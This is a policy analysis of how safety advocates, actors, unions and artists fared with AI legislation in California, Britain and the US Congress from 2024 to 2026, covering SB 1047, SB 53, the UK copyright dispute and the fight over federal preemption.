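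OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called it fundamentally flawed and argued for a national approach. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, feared the bill would discourage developers from publishing models for others to modify. Developers cannot recall published copies, so they might be held responsible for what others did with them. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown switch only for models the developer directly controlled.

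Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. After Wiener narrowed it in August, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, with an initial count of 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024).

### Why actors wrote about catastrophe

Separately, SAG-AFTRA called AB 2602, a 2024 bill on contracts for digital replicas, one of its top legislative priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The Senate passed the bill 37 to 1, and Newsom signed it in September along with a second bill on replicas.

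The union and the National Organization for Women also wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) quotes a warning that it could become "too late to impose safety guardrails". On September 24 more than 120 actors and producers sent their own open letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The signers included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and leaders of SAG-AFTRA. They wrote that grave dangers from AI were no longer science fiction. The passage quoted by GovTech relies on warnings from engineers, academics and policymakers and does not mention actors' pay or likeness.

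Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, told The Verge that performers cared about safe AI in addition to the protections Newsom had just signed. Sean Astin, who later became the union's president, wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest language models and the computer clusters of giant technology companies. The actors seem to have been sincerely concerned about AI safety, and also to have shared an opponent with the safety groups in the large technology companies.

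The open letter came after Newsom had signed the replica bills, so its signatories kept supporting the safety bill after winning their own protections. Groups that win a carve-out usually leave the coalition. But SB 1047 put duties on AI developers and none on the studios that hire actors, so backing it did not hurt the union in its contract talks.

Voice actors linked the two causes more explicitly. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) published a letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. He signed only AB 2013.

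### Polls from both sides

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results ranged from 28% to 80% support.

| Poll, 2024 | Who was asked | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for a co-sponsor, September | 1,136 voters nationwide | The bill's tests and safeguards, with examples of catastrophes | 80% | Not given in the press release |
| AIPI, July | California voters | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
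| AIPI, with an economist opposed to the bill | California voters | Wording drafted jointly | Over 60% | About 25% |
| Poll promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, August | Likely California voters | Among other things, that such rules might drive away companies and jobs | 28% | 46% |

The YouGov question, published by the Economic Security Project (2024), named biological weapons and a shutdown of the power grid, and mentioned no drawback. The Chamber's poll did roughly the opposite and offered a neutral option, which 26% chose. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* is the most credible of the four polls because the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, drafted it with an opponent of the bill. It suggests that most Californians would have supported the bill after hearing a fair argument against it.

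Counterarguments may also widen the gap between the parties. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which told people that opponents expected small and open-source developers to suffer most, 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supported the bill. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californians the next summer and found that the parties differed only slightly on AI guardrails and that respondents thought the government should require safety testing. Democrats and Republicans can agree more easily on a general principle than on a bill with organized opponents.

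The sponsors emphasized support within the technology industry. AIPI found that 64% of voters who worked in tech supported the bill, five points more than among all voters. Even if the sample included 200 tech workers, the margin of error for that group would be about seven points, so the poll does not show that tech workers were more supportive than other voters.

### The veto and the bill that replaced it

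Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Governor of California, 2024). He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

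Newsom then appointed a working group, led by Li and two others, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish summaries of risk assessments |
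| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required; disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Oversight | New state board | Incident reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |

The veto message implied that the next law should cover more models. But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The working group may have changed Newsom's mind about scope, but it is more likely that he had objected to the duties more than to the number of companies covered.

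According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Wiener made further concessions in 2025 to address opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and assessments of models that companies use only internally became confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that technology lobbying had weakened the law.

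The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener announced the main transparency rules in July. The Assembly's 45 to 7 vote on September 12 is therefore a better measure of support for the current law.

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, accepted the cuts and co-sponsored SB 53. Economic Security California Action announced the signing in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair, took the softer position of opposing SB 53 unless it was amended. The safety groups gave up the proposed power to stop a dangerous release in return for the first disclosure duties that Newsom would sign.

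AI safety groups have since recovered a little. In 2026 California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a framework for independent AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This falls short of SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to submit to audits. Newsom also signed AB 1864, which makes gene synthesis companies check their customers and the genetic material they ship. That law addresses one route to a biological weapon but doesn't regulate AI developers.

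### Automated bosses

The labor federation's main AI bill in 2025 was SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people and required them to tell workers about such systems. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, saying its notice rules were too broad. The federation had endorsed SB 53 before it knew whether SB 7 would become law.

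It came back with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which Newsom signed on September 30. Employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result and the worker must receive a notice. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no other American state with such a ban. They also note that the act forbids using these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them.

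Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had asked for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Newsom vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers. One of the new laws requires employers to disclose whether AI caused a mass layoff, which is close to what Warner and Hawley have proposed in Congress. The unions won mostly through their own leverage, as their leaders had told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that his decisions on the nine bills would affect their support.

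### Copyright disclosure

Visual artists did worst. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 would have let the owner of a registered copyright ask a developer whether it had trained on the work. The developer would have had 30 days to search its data and send the owner a list, or face damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and each further day would have counted as a new violation. AB 2013 requires only general summaries of training data, so, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) pointed out, an illustrator who wants to know whether a particular drawing was used has to sue. SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored AB 412 with the voice actors' association and the Concept Art Association.

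The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 to 16 in May 2025, but the bill stalled in the Senate that July and carried over to 2026. Bauer-Kahan then accepted amendments that removed detailed technical requirements and gave developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue. The bill cleared two Senate committees in June, the second by 12 to 0. On August 13 the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, held it back without a recorded vote (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026). The bill died when the two-year session ended on August 31.

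Opposition to the bill extended beyond the technology industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, fought it for two years, and Mullin (2026) argued on the foundation's behalf in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers could not comply in practice. Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, which favor freer use of creative work, also opposed it. Artists and safety groups both wanted disclosure, but organizations that might otherwise be expected to criticize large AI companies opposed the artists' version.

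### Who supported whom

The official lists of supporters show little overlap between the partners by then. Only four of the 48 supporters listed for SB 53 in September 2025 were also among the 33 listed for AB 412 in June 2026: the California Democratic Party, the state labor federation, TechEquity Action and Transparency Coalition.ai. None is an artists' organization or a group devoted mainly to extinction risk. SAG-AFTRA is not on the SB 53 list, and SB 53's three co-sponsors are not on the AB 412 list.

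A group missing from a bill's list of supporters did not necessarily oppose it, because legislative staff list only organizations that register a position. The SB 53 list, for example, leaves out Anthropic, which supported the bill. The Economic Security Project (2025) also counted celebrities among SB 53's supporters, so some performers probably stayed in the coalition. Still, an organization can formally endorse another group's bill with a single letter, and neither the actors' union nor the safety groups seem to have sent one.

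Their opponents were much more consistent. All eight organizations listed against SB 53, including the Chamber and the trade association TechNet, also opposed AB 412, and the Chamber led the opposition to SB 947. Trade associations employ staff to follow every bill that affects their members, while an illustrators' group with a few volunteers has to choose which bills to work on.

Safety advocates came out of the session with a weakened law. Performers got none of the copyright disclosure they wanted, but bills about likeness alone gave them further protection against misuse of their voice and likeness in 2025 and 2026. Unions got little in 2025 but a great deal in 2026. Visual artists were left with the training-data summaries they had won in 2024.

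Those who lost kept campaigning but mostly returned to their own causes. In *standing strong* (2026), an artist describes filling a hall at Stanford for a hearing on AB 412 in December 2025 and going back to Sacramento twice the following June. The labor federation is the exception. It supported SB 1047, SB 53 and AB 412 as well as its own bills. It represents screenwriters' and actors' unions along with warehouse and office workers, so its members between them have more than one of the three worries.

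None of these groups has yet had to defend SB 53 against repeal or ask for the stronger duties that Wiener gave up. The unions' leverage in 2026 came partly from Newsom's expected presidential campaign, and California will have a new governor in January 2027.

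## Britain: the copyright dispute and the delayed AI bill

British ministers came to favor one large AI bill covering both copyright and safety, which they have yet to introduce. California's legislators instead wrote a separate bill for each worry about AI.

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. By July the promise was vaguer. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024*, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and did not name a bill.

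### What opt-out, licensing and transparency require

On December 17, 2024, the government opened a consultation on copyright. British law allows copying works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial, so a company that downloads copyrighted pictures in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a license. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the consultation's four options: leave the law alone, strengthen it to require a license in every case, let developers copy freely, or let them copy unless the owner has objected. Ministers preferred the last option, known as opt-out.

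Under opt-out, a developer could copy any work it could lawfully access, such as a picture on a public website, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software can read. Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, would have to find and obey these reservations. AI companies wanted reservations tied to a location, as with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. Rights holders wanted an objection to cover every copy of a work, because an illustrator can't put a notice on every site that reposts her drawings. OpenAI complained that if owners could object at any time, it would have to recheck its data before each training run.

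The effect of the opt-out would have depended on how many owners objected. If most did, developers would have needed licenses for much the same material as before. If few did, perhaps because objecting was too difficult, the result would have been close to free copying. The government admitted that it could not predict which would happen.

Licensing makes the developer responsible for getting permission before copying any work. Developers copy works when they download them, convert them to a suitable format and train the model, and again if they later adapt the model with specialized material. A general-purpose model needs billions of pieces of data, so the developer would have to negotiate bulk licenses with publishers, picture libraries and collecting societies. Licenses can also restrict how the model is used or require audits.

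Britain already requires licenses for most commercial AI training done in the country, but large AI companies told the government that they train elsewhere, usually in the United States. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court rejected another claim because the model did not store copies of the pictures, and that ruling was under appeal in March 2026. A licensing rule therefore does little for British artists unless it also covers models trained abroad.

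Transparency rules would require developers to disclose what they had trained on, but not to pay for it. Creators want such rules because they cannot sue or bargain over copying they don't know about. A clause proposed in the House of Commons in May 2025, which Westminster Brief reproduces, would have made crawler operators disclose their identity, their purpose and whom they share data with. It would also have required them to use separate crawlers for separate functions, and required that blocking one not make a website harder to find in search engines. Technology companies accepted transparency in principle but wanted to set the standards themselves and keep them general.

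Of the consultation's 11,520 responses, 3% favored opt-out. Most responses came from the creative industries, and many repeated template letters. Some AI developers also disliked opt-out, because they expected so many owners to object that it would make little difference. The creators' organizations behind *Brave New World?* said that 95% of respondents supported licensing, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*. That figure reflects how well the organizations mobilized their members rather than public opinion.

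### Five defeats in the House of Lords

Musicians led the public campaign. More than 1,000 of them released a silent album in February 2025, and Elton John threatened legal action that May. In Parliament, the campaign centered on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered data sharing and digital government and did not mention AI training. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, led the attempt to add transparency duties to the bill. The Lords, most of whom are appointed, can amend a bill and send it back, but they usually give way if the elected Commons insists.

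The Lords defeated the government on copyright five times, first by 145 to 126 in January 2025. The other four defeats came within about three weeks in May and June, by 272 to 125, 289 to 118, 242 to 116 and 221 to 116. The Commons removed the amendments each time.

The May 22 debate, published in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), shows why the two sides could not agree. The latest amendment would have led to rules giving copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about how developers had obtained and used their works. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, objected that the amendment contained no enforcement powers and left too much to the discretion of whoever held his office. His objection had some merit, but supporters had worded the amendment to say that ministers "may" act so that it would not commit public money, because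 the Commons can reject Lords amendments that do. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, argued that later legislation would come too late for many creative workers.

Kyle also apologized for some of the government's handling of the dispute. He regretted that the consultation had overlapped with the bill, and that naming a preferred option had made him appear to take sides. He no longer believed opt-out could bring the two sides together.

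The Lords gave way in June. In return, the government committed to publishing a report on copyright and an economic impact assessment within nine months, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Kyle also set up a working group of members of both houses, according to Hogan Lovells.

### Did copyright delay the AI bill?

Kyle proposed a comprehensive law later instead of the amendment. During the May 22 debate, the Labour MP Bayo Alaba asked when the government would introduce "the promised AI and IP Bill". Kyle did not dispute the description, but gave no date. About two weeks later, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed AI legislation by at least a year so that it could cover safety and copyright together. They had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit large language models to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

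Kyle's remarks fit that report but do not confirm it. He was defending his approach to copyright and did not tell the Commons that a safety bill was waiting for the copyright issue to be settled. There is good evidence that ministers linked the two issues, but only unnamed sources said so explicitly.

The safety bill was already late by then. Early in 2025, unnamed Labour sources had told *The Guardian* that ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. In February, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe at a summit in Paris. Copyright cannot explain this first delay, because Kyle still expected to settle that question through the consultation.

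The copyright dispute may explain part of the AI bill's delay, as the two issues were evidently still linked in Whitehall before the King's Speech of May 2026. People briefed on the copyright process told the *Financial Times* that ministers were rethinking their approach and gathering more evidence. Officials no longer expected an AI bill in the speech, and any new law might slip into the following year, according to PYMNTS.

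In March 2026 the government published the report it owed the Lords. The government no longer preferred opt-out, would not change copyright law until it was confident of the results, and offered to develop best practice on transparency with industry. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the King's Speech on May 13 announced 37 bills but no plans for further regulation of AI or for AI and copyright. One of the bills would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Ministers did not return to the short safety bill even after postponing changes to copyright law, which suggests that copyright was not the main obstacle.

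Hopes of investment explain that choice better. *The Guardian* reported in June 2025 that ministers feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That fear is hard to separate from the wish to stay close to Washington, since most of those companies are American. In its March report, the government was no longer sure that copyright reform would bring significant AI investment, because developers can train wherever the law suits them. *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward* (Lacy and Collett, 2026) points out that Britain ranks third in the world for AI investment under its existing copyright law. Ministers may still believe that a safety law would put investors off, but they have published no similar assessment of its likely effect.

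Ministers also had a tactical reason to avoid a separate safety bill. The Lords had tried to add provisions on AI training to a data bill and would almost certainly have tried again with an AI bill, so even a short bill on model testing could have become another fight over copyright. Copyright therefore probably prolonged a delay that began for other reasons, and its effect was strongest between the summer of 2025 and the following spring.

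### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and pressure for a law grew within weeks. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and stop developers from passing responsibility for harms on to their customers. Its examples include sexualized deepfakes and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

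The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was also promoting a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmaneuver people. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

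Later that month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended not legislating on the grounds that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) asked about the copyright claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who called it an overstatement. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution.

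A bigger weakness in the argument is that copyright law cannot stop a dangerous model trained in the United States from being used in Britain, or against it. It also covers who owns the training data, not what the finished model can do, so it would not stop a company with enough licenses from building a dangerous model. Narayan was also relying on a barrier that the government had proposed to lower in December 2024. The artists who defended that barrier had not offered it as a substitute for safety law, as the minister was now doing.

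The government replied to the human rights committee on November 20, six days late, and stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and that the world might be approaching a point where AI improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers, and steering AI toward beneficial uses. The commitments do not include copyright or pay.

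When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at the November 2027 summit but accepted that governments may need to act sooner. There is no timetable for a domestic law. Putting international agreement first gives ministers a new reason to wait, unrelated to artists, and makes the timing depend partly on other G20 members, including the United States, whose displeasure was one of the original reasons for delay.

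### What the British public wants

British voters did not force the delay. Of the countries studied, Britain showed the strongest support for safety in the seven-country experiment and for an independent regulator in the 11-country survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, found in 2025 that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier, and that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

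Public opinion on copyright is less settled. In the British poll that the UCL team compared with its survey of researchers, fewer than four in ten people wanted companies to get explicit permission for training, and a quarter did not know. The artists' position had much less support there than in the consultation, where support was nearly unanimous. Many people have presumably never thought about training data.

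None of these polls covered the drawbacks that seem to have worried ministers, such as lost investment or a quarrel with Washington, or offered a choice between a safety law now and a combined law later. Large majorities also don't show that people will act. In Social Change Lab's British experiment, job losses moved people to act about four times as much as extinction did. The artists had the backing of celebrities, trade bodies and a determined group in the Lords, while the safety bill had wide approval but, in 2025, few people who would punish ministers politically for dropping it.

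### Who lost more from joining the issues

Creators gained a good deal by attaching their demands to the data bill. Ministers wanted that bill passed, so the Lords could obtain a report by delaying it, and the government later abandoned opt-out. The combined AI bill gave creators nothing. Ministers used it to refuse a transparency requirement in 2025, promising something better, and 18 months later creators have neither the bill nor the duty to disclose.

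Safety campaigners lost more from the delay than creators did. If Parliament does nothing, British copyright law continues to require permission for commercial training, which is most of what creators wanted from legislation. Delay leaves creators without the information they need to enforce that law, but it also prevents the change they feared most. Safety campaigners remain without the protection they want, because no British law requires the developer of a powerful model to test it for dangerous abilities.

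The harm came more from how ministers combined the issues than from any conflict between the groups. A requirement to test models would have taken nothing from artists, and the Lords' transparency amendments would not have weakened that requirement. The Labour MP James Frith suggested a possible link in the May 2025 debate, when he asked Kyle whether transparency should be a condition of all AI development and not just a copyright matter. A bill based on that idea could have required developers to disclose their training sources to creators and their test results to a regulator. But ministers never published a draft of the combined bill, so the two groups had no text to support together.

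## The US fight over federal limits on state AI laws, and the 2026 elections

While British ministers put off a national AI law, American states passed dozens of their own, and technology companies asked Congress to stop them. Congress can do so through preemption, in which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The federal law usually sets a national rule, so companies don't have to follow different rules in each state. In 2025, however, Republicans proposed a ban on state AI rules with no national rule to replace them.

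### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, H.R. 1, by a single vote. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that make AI easier to use and laws that treat AI like any other technology. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

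The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Under his committee's June text, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

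The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also wanted it. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow companies down and burden small firms most. That is a good argument for a single national rule, which the clause did not include.

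More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing the ban, according to MeriTalk, and so did 40 attorneys general from both parties. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and worried about the popular internet grants. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. The ban would have undercut the Teamsters' campaign for human operators in autonomous trucks. Performers wanted to keep state laws against AI copies of their voices.

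These groups were defending different laws, but all the laws depended on the states' power to pass them, so the groups didn't have to agree on what makes a good AI rule. Supporting California's SB 1047 had required more, because actors had to endorse duties to prevent catastrophes.

### Tennessee and the short-lived deal

In 2024 Tennessee, home of Nashville's country music business, became the first state to protect singers against AI imitation. By the state's own count, music supports more than 61,000 jobs there. The ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) lets artists sue over unauthorized AI copies of their voice, and lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. The law therefore appealed to both artists and record companies, which often disagree about money.

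Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, took up their cause. In May 2025 the country singer Martina McBride told a Senate hearing that artists needed the proposed No Fakes Act on digital copies. Blackburn said there that Tennessee needed its own protections until Congress passed a law to replace them. She announced a campaign for governor that August. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes on H.R. 1, so a single Republican's objections mattered far more than usual.

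Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban to five years for states that wanted access to the $500 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. States could keep laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image, voice and likeness, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition made the exemptions much weaker, because a company sued under the ELVIS Act could have argued that the law burdened its product.

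The deal lasted about a day. By Monday evening Blackburn had become a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the whole clause, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). She said the compromise could still let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, exactly a year after the ELVIS Act took effect (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, which was a vote to keep the ban. MeriTalk mistakenly reported it as the only yes vote.

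The vote count exaggerates how much senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause he had championed. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, senators had little to gain from defending a provision that was going to lose, and Republican leaders still had to pass the rest of the bill. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

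The vote was also not about catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, praised state action on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Safety campaigners still gained a great deal from musicians' and parents' opposition to the ban. California enacted SB 53, a safety law, three months later, and under the Senate's version of the ban the state would have had to choose between enforcing it and taking the new grants.

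The episode also tested whether a carve-out would work. Cruz offered exemptions to two of the partners, but the partners' main ally in his party rejected the offer. The exemptions were weak, though, and senators had only a day to consider them, so a better offer might have worked.

### The executive order of December 2025

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. It also restricted some federal money, including broadband grants, for states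 that did not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order asked White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order's exemptions applied to that draft law. The advisers were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The law firm Moore & Van Allen quotes a fourth exemption for "other topics as shall be determined". The exemptions did not limit the task force, so a state could still be sued over a child-safety law.

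The list of exemptions left out laws protecting artists' likenesses, which Cruz had been willing to exempt in June, and state laws on automated hiring and firing. Safety rules were worse off than either, because the order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information, and disclosure is the core of SB 53.

### What Congress did in 2026

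The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists the five priorities, which Sacks called the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Creators were included again, but the framework left it to the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal and recommended that Congress not interfere, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). That left photographers and novelists who wanted a licensing law without one.

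Blackburn had released her own draft two days earlier. According to Alston & Bird, it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The White House was reportedly coordinating closely with her, Duball wrote in *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. She had blocked the earlier ban and was now helping to shape its replacement, as an advocate for music.

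Catastrophic risk was not one of the five priorities. It was also not among the seven areas, including workforce development and free speech, listed in the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. But in the framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on "AI development", the category that contains most safety rules.

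In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, as did House Democrats within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and safety campaigners were again on the same side, but they agreed only in opposing the draft.

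By September, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger federal duties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

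They had published no text by mid-September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Congress went into the November elections without passing a preemption law.

### Who gets a carve-out

If carve-outs weaken the coalition partners they leave out, safety rules look most at risk, because no industry depends on them for income. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 can be used to test this.

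| Proposal | What states could keep | State rules on AI development | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Laws that ease AI's use or apply to all technologies | Blocked for ten years | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz deal, June 2025 | Also laws on child safety and likeness, with conditions | Blocked for five years in states that took the grants | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI | A target for lawsuits and a future law | A possible disclosure standard |
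| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on matters other than AI development | Blocked for three years | Audits twice a year |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not public | Overridden | Duty of care and power to block releases |

No proposal exempted state safety rules, as the argument predicts. But the lack of an industry behind those rules is not a good explanation, because child safety has no industry behind it either and was the most reliable exemption. Legislators find it hard to refuse parents who have lost a child, and gain nothing politically by opposing them. Safety rules have no comparable advocates, because nobody has yet lost a relative to an AI that escaped human control.

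Organization does not explain which groups won exemptions either. Unions have millions of members and full-time lobbyists, yet no proposal exempted state laws on automated firing. The exemptions mostly went to people whom Republican negotiators needed: Tennessee musicians because of Blackburn, parents because both parties court them, and governors who wanted control over data centers. Unions were mostly allied with Democrats. Safety campaigners were a small movement not concentrated in any one state, and had little to offer a Republican senator in the summer of 2025.

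As the last column shows, by 2026 the drafts that would remove state safety rules offered federal ones in exchange. The rules in the Senate talks were stronger than SB 53, which cannot stop a model's release. A developer's model is the same product in every state, so a single federal test makes more sense for catastrophic risk than for a school's use of chatbots. Safety campaigners might sensibly accept such a trade, although a later Congress or agency could weaken the federal rules while the bar on state laws remained. The trade would be worse for unions, which could lose state rules on workplace software and get no federal ones in return. The June draft focused more narrowly on AI development and might have spared many workplace laws, but unions still opposed it.

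### The committees and their money

Companies that wanted preemption also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Super PACs spent $79 million to support or oppose AI in races for 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

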